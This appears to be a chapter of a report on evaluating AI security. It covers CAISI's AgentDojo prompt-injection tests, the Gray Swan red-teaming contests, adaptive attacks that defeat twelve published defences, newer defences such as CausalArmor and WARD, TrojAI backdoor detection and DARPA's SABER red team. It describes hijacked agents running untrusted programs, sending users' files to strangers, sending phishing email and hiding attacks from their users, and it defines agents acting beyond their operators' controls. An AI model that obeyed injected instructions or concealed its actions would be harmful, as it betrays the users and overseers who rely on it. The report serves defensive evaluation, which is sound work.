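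The gap between results on the older attacks and the new ones makes it harder to compare model versions. CAISI found the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more robust against the older attacks than the previous version, but reported no score for the previous version against the new attacks, so the improvement against attackers who adapt may have been much smaller.

CAISI also added more dangerous tasks for the attacker to attempt. In one, the agent had a command line on a simulated computer, and the attacker tried to make it download and run a program from an untrusted address. In others, the attacker tried to make the agent send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed the attacker's instructions in all three kinds of task.

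The average success rate was 57% across five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. This average is a poor measure of risk because it weights the tasks equally, although they differed greatly in success rate and potential harm. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and could give an attacker control of the computer. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would do great harm.

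When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. This is a large increase, but if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, fewer than one scenario in a billion would withstand all 25. About a fifth did, which means that a single attempt succeeded about 71% of the time in the others (0.57/0.80). Repetition evidently helped in some scenarios but not in others.

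CAISI left tests of added defences, such as filters, to future work. Its figures therefore describe one model, and nobody can use them to calculate how much of the damage a defence would undo. DFOM measures this for GARD's defences.

### AgentDojo in Inspect

CAISI published its improved version of AgentDojo, which fixes bugs and can run many tests at once. According to NIST's catalogue entry for the code, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, this version also connects to Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for testing language models.

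Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the guide to the same test in Inspect's public collection, shows that a standard run takes little work. The tester installs two Python packages, types one command naming the test and the model, and reads the logs. The guide's example is GPT-4o, a commercial model that outsiders can only query. The test measures both how well the agent does its user's work and how well it resists attack, so an agent can't do well on the test by refusing to do anything.

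Inspect plays much the same role in testing agents as Armory does in testing image classifiers. Anyone can repeat the ready-made test in an afternoon, but CAISI needed skilled people to write its stronger attacks.

### The Gray Swan contests

Offering prizes is one way to attract many such people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI and several AI developers. Participants attacked agents with simulated tools and tried to make them leak private data, take forbidden actions, produce prohibited content or adopt goals that conflicted with their instructions. Gray Swan held a follow-up contest, apparently in late 2025, limited to prompt injections hidden in outside material. Dziemian and colleagues, who included staff from CAISI and UK AISI, analysed this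 follow-up.

| | Contest of March 2025 | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Every model failed at least once in both contests. The similar rates in the last row are weak evidence about progress, because the follow-up used different models and scenarios and, in most cases, required the agent to hide the attack from its user.

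The success rate depends as much on the choice of denominator as on the models. In the follow-up, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts. Both rates are far below CAISI's 81%, which measures one finished attack, because a contest's attempts include all the failures made while developing such an attack.

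In the 2025 contest, indirect attacks, which reach the agent through outside material, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A developer who tests an agent only through its chat window will therefore miss most of the risk.

An automated judge made the first decision on each entry, and participants could appeal to human experts from the institutes. This probably raised the measured rates slightly, because participants hoping for a prize had reason to appeal wrongly rejected attacks but not wrongly accepted ones.

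#### Ranking the models

Success rates in the follow-up ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To make the comparison fair, the organisers gave the models random names that differed for each participant, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

The conditions still weren't equal. The organisers switched off extended reasoning in most models but left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 contest late, after participants had had time to practise on other models, which may have inflated its attack success rate. Both papers report only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so a buyer can't use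 one as a guide to the other.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents that respond in a single turn, because participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause. Few real attackers know that much. But a better attacker with the same knowledge might succeed more often than the participants did. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

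Developers of the tested models helped to pay for both contests, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on the follow-up. To avoid this kind of conflict of interest, GARD barred the teams that built defences from the testbed contract. The contests reduced the risk of bias by hiding model names and using outside attackers, but the sponsors also helped to design the scenarios.

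#### What Gray Swan released

Gray Swan turned successful attacks from the 2025 contest into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks and ran it on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. With one attack per target behaviour, models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, the rate approached 100% for most models. These results are close to what would be expected if the attempts were independent, in which case a 20% rate would rise to 89% over ten attempts. Retries may have helped more than in CAISI's test because each was a different attack, although Gray Swan had selected these attacks because they had worked before. It planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, so that developers could not simply train against the known attacks.

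For the follow-up, Gray Swan published the scenarios and testing software without most of the attacks. It gave each developer the data on that developer's models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. It gave CAISI and UK AISI everything. The public set has 95 attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen and failed on every closed model.

Those 95 attacks should have a success rate near zero on the closed models from the contest, because Gray Swan chose them for that property. The result would be almost no evidence of how secure those models are. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the most robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. A useful suite therefore needs attacks that beat the most robust models, and those attacks are also the most dangerous to publish.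 Outsiders can write their own attacks or ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks.

The contest has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a developer that took part, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, followed by a three-week bug bounty on commercial agents. Dziemian and colleagues wanted new scenarios and the latest models each time because fixed benchmarks go out of date quickly. However, this means that a lower success rate in a later round could be due to either better models or harder scenarios. Reusing a few secret scenarios in every round would help to distinguish between the two.

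### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The contests mostly compared models, while Nasr and colleagues tested defences. These researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier helped to defeat the image defences that hid their gradients or that developers had tested without adapting their attacks. They thought that researchers working on language models were making a worse version of the same mistake, since many developers reused a fixed list of old attacks.

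The researchers chose 12 defences of four kinds. Some add instructions to the model's prompt, some retrain the model on examples of attacks, and some filter the model's inputs or outputs. Others plant a secret check that an attack is supposed to disturb. For each defence, they picked whichever of their automated attack methods seemed most likely to work. All the methods propose attacks, score them and use the scores to produce better ones.

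| Defence | Kind | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retraining | 100% |
| StruQ | Retraining | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Retraining | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret check | every case tested |
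| MELON | Secret check | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo's stock attacks. The researchers got rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching with the same attacks, so the low figures were repeatable. But they were poor evidence of how well the defences would resist an attacker who adapts, as CAISI had found on the same benchmark nine months earlier.

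Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure as far as they could, so the tasks and models differ from row to row and the table doesn't rank the defences. PIGuard's 71%, for example, doesn't establish that it is the best of the filters. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much harder each defence made the attack. They accept that a filter that stops careless attackers can still be worth having, even if a determined one gets through.

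The results for MetaSecAlign also show how much a measured success rate depends on how testers count attempts. Meta's SecAlign-70B, apparently a version of the same system, took part in the Gray Swan follow-up, where no model had an attack success rate above 8.5%. The 96% comes from a search that kept improving its attack on a scenario, whereas the contest's rate counts every attempt, including early, unrefined ones. A buyer who compared the two rates directly would misjudge which test was harder.

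#### The human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Without the number of attempts against each defence, these counts can't show that MELON is the strongest of the three.

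The comparison between people and software is also a little unfair to the software, because a defence counts as beaten if any one of several hundred people gets through. The collective result is still the relevant one for an agent's developer, since an agent on the public internet also faces many attackers. A developer can learn a good deal about an image classifier from AutoAttack alone, but a failed automated attack is much weaker evidence that an agent is secure. The researchers advise developers to let people who have full details of the system's defences attack it.

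### Defences that limit what an agent can do

All 12 defences depend in some way on how a model reacts to the attacker's text. Another approach tries to prevent a fooled model from doing harm. CaMeL, which was not among the 12, separates the user's instructions from outside data and restricts how the data can influence the agent's actions. Its designers include Carlini, Tramèr and others from Nasr's team. In a related design, DRIFT, the agent makes a plan from the user's request before reading anything else, and the system then enforces that plan.

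If a user asks for a summary of the day's email, for example, the plan has no step for sending files, so an instruction to send them will fail even if the model tries to follow it. The protection is weaker when the harmful action resembles the legitimate one. In one of the Gray Swan scenarios, the attacker tried to make an email-sorting agent mark an important message as read, an action an email assistant may well need permission to take.

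Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, object that such systems often slow the agent down or restrict useful work even when nobody is attacking it. Their alternative checks an agent only when it proposes a risky action, such as sending a message or running a program. For a proposed action *Y* and the full text *C* that the agent has read, they measure the influence of each piece of text *X* by removing it:

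$$\Delta_X(Y)=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent proposes to email a file to a stranger. The model gives this action a probability of 0.50 with all the text, 0.45 with the user's request removed and 0.005 with the web page removed. The request's influence is ln(0.50/0.45), or 0.11, and the web page's is ln(0.50/0.005), or 4.6. Because the page influences the action far more than the request does, the system has another model clean the page, deletes the agent's reasoning since it read the page, and lets the agent decide again. In practice the researchers also divide each influence by the length of the action's text.

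Kim and colleagues report success rates near zero on AgentDojo, with almost no loss of speed or usefulness. They also prove a bound. Over *T* steps with *m* possible malicious actions, the probability that the agent takes any of them is at most

$$T\,m\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Here β is how strongly the model favours the right action when it has no outside text, and γ is how strongly the cleaned text favours the right action over the malicious ones. With ten steps and five malicious actions, the limit is 0.2% if β + γ is 10. If β + γ is 3, the formula gives 2.5, which is no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. The proof also assumes that γ is positive, meaning that the cleaning has worked. The defender can compute the certificate from randomised smoothing for each image, whereas this bound rests on an assumption about a language model that reads the attacker's text. MetaSecAlign also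 had a rate near zero on AgentDojo before anyone attacked it adaptively.

#### A filter trained against an adapting attacker

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, also use a filter, but train it against an attacker that adapts. An attacking model rewrites prompt injections until some get past the filter, the researchers retrain the filter on those, and the process repeats. This resembles the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which Nasr and colleagues single out for giving image models real robustness. Cao and colleagues claim near-perfect detection on unfamiliar test sets and robustness to adaptive attacks. So far these claims come from the filter's developers, as those for the 12 defences did.

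Their comparison of existing filters is useful whatever becomes of WARD. It gives the percentage of attacks that each model detected in five collections:

| Model used as a filter | WARD-Test | Pop-ups | EIA | VPI | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1 | 99.6 | 100 | 85.0 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.7 | 68.9 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 23.2 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 54.6 | 45.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 32.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 77.5 | 0.0 |

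The ranking of these defences depends on the collection, as it does for image defences. Prompt Guard beats Llama Guard by 23 points on VPI but trails it by 45 on WASP. Even the small Gemma model beats GPT-5.4 on VPI, although it is far behind on pop-ups.

Detection rates also leave out false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97.4% of the attacks in WARD-Test, more than GPT-5.4. But its overall accuracy was 90.4%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless pages if half the pages were harmless. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 5%. If an agent read 20 harmless pages for one task, a filter using Claude Sonnet 4.6 would interrupt it about three times, and one using GPT-5.4 about once.

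### NIST's work in 2026

CAISI has continued to compare models. Its evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that they were easier to hijack than leading American ones, and in some cases easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware or giving away login details. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on the security of agents in a Federal Register notice (2026). The notice mentioned measures such as giving an agent only the access it needs.

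Some of NIST's security tests measure a model's ability to attack rather than its defences. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports how well the model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. A high score means that the model would make a more capable attacker, but does not show whether someone could hijack it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST also launched a testbed programme that month, which uses sequestered data, meaning test material that the evaluator holds back.

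By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". That month it and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaches its operator's controls by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed.

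This definition leaves out most of what the hijacking tests measure. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the agencies treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed. If an agent deletes a client's files on its own initiative, that may be a control incident, but if it does so because of hidden text in an email, the primary cause is an ordinary attack. Investigators will often have to find the hidden text to tell which happened, but the attacks in the Gray Swan follow-up were meant to leave no sign in the agent's reply.

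On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft of a new taxonomy that focuses on attacks against agents and ways to reduce the damage, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy is meant to give later standards and guides a common vocabulary.

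## What agencies publish and what they hold back

DARPA released the tools and data from GARD but apparently not the final scores. In TrojAI, NIST published the scores but withheld the test models. For SABER, which involves vehicles the armed forces could soon use, DARPA has described its plans in detail but has not published results.

| | GARD | TrojAI | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test software | Public | Public | Shared within the programme |
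| Test material | Public | Training models public, test models sealed | Military vehicles, at exercises for cleared staff |
| Scores | Baselines public, final scores apparently not | Public leaderboard | Apparently none so far |
| Papers | No restrictions expected on basic research | 127 listed | DARPA must approve each one |

### Draper's case for openness

In December 2021 DARPA put Armory, ART, the APRICOT photographs and Google's teaching material into one public collection. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, justified this by comparing it with cryptography. In a statement that MeriTalk quoted, he said cryptographers had found that technology improves when its makers are open to "letting people take a run at things". Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret, so years of failed public attacks are evidence that an algorithm is secure.

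Outsiders have exposed weak AI defences in much the same way. Tramèr and colleagues had the code for one image defence, so they could see that it owed its score to rounding errors. But Draper acknowledged in his Open Source Initiative interview that cryptographers can say how much security a longer key adds, while AI researchers have no equivalent. A defence that survives ten public attacks may fail against the eleventh, and nobody can calculate how likely that is. Openness is therefore much more useful for exposing bad defences than for establishing that a defence is good.

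Draper also wanted defences to spread before large-scale attacks began. Private cars are not military equipment, but an enemy who could make a city's self-driving cars crash could paralyse the city. He added that secure American software is of little use if developers combine it with insecure software from elsewhere. These are mainly arguments for publishing defences, but developers can't test a defence without attacks, so a useful toolbox has to contain both.

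### What the release gave attackers

Much of the attack code was already public. According to Ecosyste.ms, ART's code repository dates from 15 March 2018, eleven months before DARPA invited proposals for GARD. GARD also barred its teams from inventing attacks, so they had little new to reveal.

Working code is still more useful than a paper because it saves everyone the time needed to rebuild an attack from its published description. Anyone who can program could write FGSM in a few lines, but a patch attack for a new detector might take weeks. Skilled attackers gain the least from a library, because they could have written the code themselves. Novices gain more, although they still have to get an altered input in front of a real system. Testers probably gain the most, since they need to try dozens of attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works.

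DARPA did not think public tools were enough for attacking military systems. Its slides for SABER's bidders linked to ART and to Counterfit, a similar tool from Microsoft, beside a statement that no adequate tools existed for testing AI under operational conditions. DARPA had a reason to be critical, since it was making the case for a new programme, but the tools do lack much of what such an attack requires. They can compute a patch, for example, but someone still has to get close enough to put it in a vehicle's path.

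The case for releasing an attack is weaker when the attack is new and works on products in use. Gray Swan withheld most of its successful attacks on commercial agents. Someone could have copied those attacks and used them the same day.

### TrojAI's sealed models

The tables in the final report by Reese and colleagues list 19,264 models in TrojAI's datasets. NIST published the 8,770 training models. Another 5,466 were for testing and 5,028 were for a final check. Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into one file and uploaded it. NIST ran the file on a machine cut off from the internet and posted the score.

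The evaluators did not send the test models to the teams, because the programme's goal was automatic detectors and a person who studied a model's answers might work out the trigger by hand. This created extra engineering work for the teams, since research code tends to need its author's supervision and they could not supervise theirs. NIST's system checked for new entries only about every ten minutes, so finding out why a program would not start could be slow.

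Outsiders can check some of this process because NIST published the test software and an example detector, and opened the leaderboard to teams from outside the programme. But they can't examine the sealed models, for instance to see whether a trojan works as labelled.

Teams can tune their detectors to the test even when the models are sealed, because each score gives them some information. Suppose a team submits 20 detectors that all guess at random on 100 models. Each will be right on about 50 models on average, but the best of the 20 will typically be right on about 59. NIST limited how often teams could submit, and testing on the models reserved for the final check could show that a high score was luck. The language-model rounds had no reserved models.

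The detectors also overfitted to the public training models and to features of particular rounds. A sealed test can reveal overfitting to the training models, and NIST automatically ran each test entry on those models as well to measure the difference. A sealed test is much less useful for revealing overfitting to a round, because the sealed models come from the same round.

NIST has since published another collection, made up of models it trained for TrojAI but did not use. The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists it as "Leftovers" in a record updated in August 2026. Some of the models were surplus, while others had accuracy that was too low or trojans that were too weak. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 of them, more than in all the official datasets. NIST warns that the models may be badly trained, but they could help researchers study unreliable trojans.

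NIST can also learn things about the detectors that outsiders can't, because its *License* allows staff to run submitted detectors in internal, unpublished experiments.

### SABER's red team

According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), SABER has 24 months to build its red team, the group that plays the enemy. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said researchers knew various ways to attack AI but had not fully explored how an enemy might combine them to cause real harm. DARPA's *SABER* page lists the targets as self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

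Several contractors may develop attacks, and another contractor combines them into a toolkit. A government team leads the work on tactics and carries out the attacks. "Blue teams" provide existing vehicles. The red team can use printed objects, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as they make the AI fail. For example, it might hack a camera to corrupt its images or place an adversarial patch in the camera's view.

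DARPA planned two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make a drone's missions fail. Each exercise has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, each lasting at least a week. The red team's knowledge of the target ranges from full access to almost none.

DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness as

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}\qquad\text{with}\qquad P=\frac{N}{B}$$

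Here *B* is the vehicle's performance without an attack and *N* is its performance under attack, while *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale. The weights θ add up to 1. DARPA wants *R* to be 10%, 20% and 40% above its starting value in the later experiments of each exercise.

Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 10 metres per second to 6, so *P* is 0.6, and suppose *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.4. With equal weights, *R* is 1/0.5, or 2. If the team then halves the time and the cost without slowing the vehicle any further, *R* rises to 1/0.35, or 2.86. This 43% increase is enough to meet the final goal. If DARPA announced only this increase, an outsider could not tell whether the red team's attacks had become more damaging or only quicker and cheaper.

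The slides also seem to define *N* wrongly for the drone. They give it as the mission failure rate, which would make *R* fall as the attacks improved. DARPA presumably meant the success rate under attack. Bidders and outsiders can spot a problem like this only because DARPA published the formula.

### What SABER keeps secret

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders, sets out the secrecy rules. SABER is a Secret programme. Everyone who takes part in the exercises needs a security clearance, and a lead contractor must be able to store secret material before it wins a contract. Universities can join as subcontractors, but DARPA must approve anything they want to publish.

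DARPA also told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will tell the blue teams what it finds, but making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme. Unlike GARD, SABER will therefore produce few defences that DARPA could release. SABER also excludes language models.

DARPA expected to start in early November 2025. In February 2026 it announced a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems, which will develop attack techniques and tools. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported that more contracts might follow.

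Secrecy is easier to justify for SABER than it would have been for GARD. A patch that fools a research model harms nobody, but an enemy could immediately use a working attack on a military drone, and the drone's owners may need months to fix the weakness. However, if the red team found a flaw in a camera or software that civilian vehicles also use, secrecy might keep the vehicles' makers from hearing about it.

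Some independent checks are possible despite the secrecy. DARPA wants organisations such as the Pentagon's operational test office and US Cyber Command to take over the work, and their cleared staff could repeat the tests. The public would still have to trust them. DARPA could reduce the need for trust at little risk by publishing *P*, *T* and *C* separately for each experiment, without describing the attacks.

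### How much outsiders have used the tools and data

ART, IBM Research's toolbox, has the clearest record of use. By June 2026 it had reached 1.9 million downloads, including 27,716 in the previous 30 days. The number of people using it is much smaller, because the count includes automated systems that may download the software again every time they run a test.

ART has grown by other measures too. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* records that almost 300 people had bookmarked it with a "star" on the code-sharing site GitHub within months of its launch in 2018. OpenTrain counted 6,028 stars in June 2026. Ecosyste.ms lists 131 people who had written code for ART by 2025. The Linux Foundation says contributors come from 126 organisations, but it must be using a broader definition of contributor, since 131 programmers are unlikely to have nearly as many employers.

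It is hard to say how much of this use is due to GARD, because ART existed before the programme and might have grown without it. Use of Armory would be a better measure because GARD created it, but DARPA does not appear to have published any figures.

TrojAI's organisers had hoped to engage with outside researchers more "than was achieved", according to Reese and colleagues, who add that researchers around the world did use the datasets. Their list of 127 publications covers the programme's own work, so it does not measure outside use. It also includes papers with little connection to trojans, such as one on uncertainty estimation with Gaussian processes.

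The organisers do not explain the low participation, but the work involved may have discouraged people. An outside team had to package its detector for NIST's system without pay. The models were also large. The 24 models in one language-model round took up 305 gigabytes. Across all the language-model rounds, NIST published only 25 training models, a small number for training a detector on examples.

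### Who maintains the tools

DARPA does not plan to maintain what it funds. Draper said the agency starts something that can sustain itself and then leaves. Its programme managers must also leave within five years. Draper expected IBM to continue with ART after 2024 and Two Six Technologies to continue with Armory.

IBM and other contributors continued to develop ART. Version 1.20.0, released in 2025, added support for recent versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and dropped two old software frameworks, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. A minor fix, version 1.20.1, followed on 7 July 2025. Around then, the Linux Foundation rated the project as active, with three maintainers who could approve changes and a typical response time of 30 days.

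Work on ART has slowed since then. According to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, version 1.20.1 was still the latest in June 2026, although ART had averaged a release about every five weeks over its history. OpenTrain dated the last code change to 12 December 2025. Slow development is a bigger problem for connecting ART to new models than for running old attacks, which still work as they did.

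In 2026 ART received three vulnerability reports, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, about the part that runs tests through Kubeflow, a system for managing machine-learning jobs. NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* describes one of them. A file of model weights can also contain program code, and ART loads the file without the setting that blocks such code. An attacker who supplies a malicious model can therefore take control of the computer testing it. This flaw is serious because ART is used to examine models that the tester may not trust. Red Hat (2026) still listed no corrected version on 8 July, eight weeks after it recorded the problem. People who don't use the Kubeflow part avoid these three flaws, but running any untrusted model on an isolated machine is still sensible, as NIST did with TrojAI's detectors.

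It is less certain whether Armory is still maintained. Draper spoke before the funding ended and was describing a plan, so his remark is not evidence that Two Six Technologies has kept Armory up to date. Anyone who wants to use it on a recent model should first check the date of the latest release and rerun one of the published baselines to see whether the scores match.

TrojAI has ended, and it is unclear whether its leaderboard still accepts entries in late 2026. NIST says in *Results*, its guide to the leaderboard, that it maintains one, but the guide lists past rounds only up to round 9, and the programme ran at least ten more. A leaderboard with sealed models also needs more upkeep than a toolbox, because NIST has to run every entry on its own machines. A team with a new detector may want to ask NIST before packaging it. If NIST no longer runs entries, the team can leave some of the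 public models out of training and test the detector on those with NIST's software, but nobody outside the team can confirm that they were left out.
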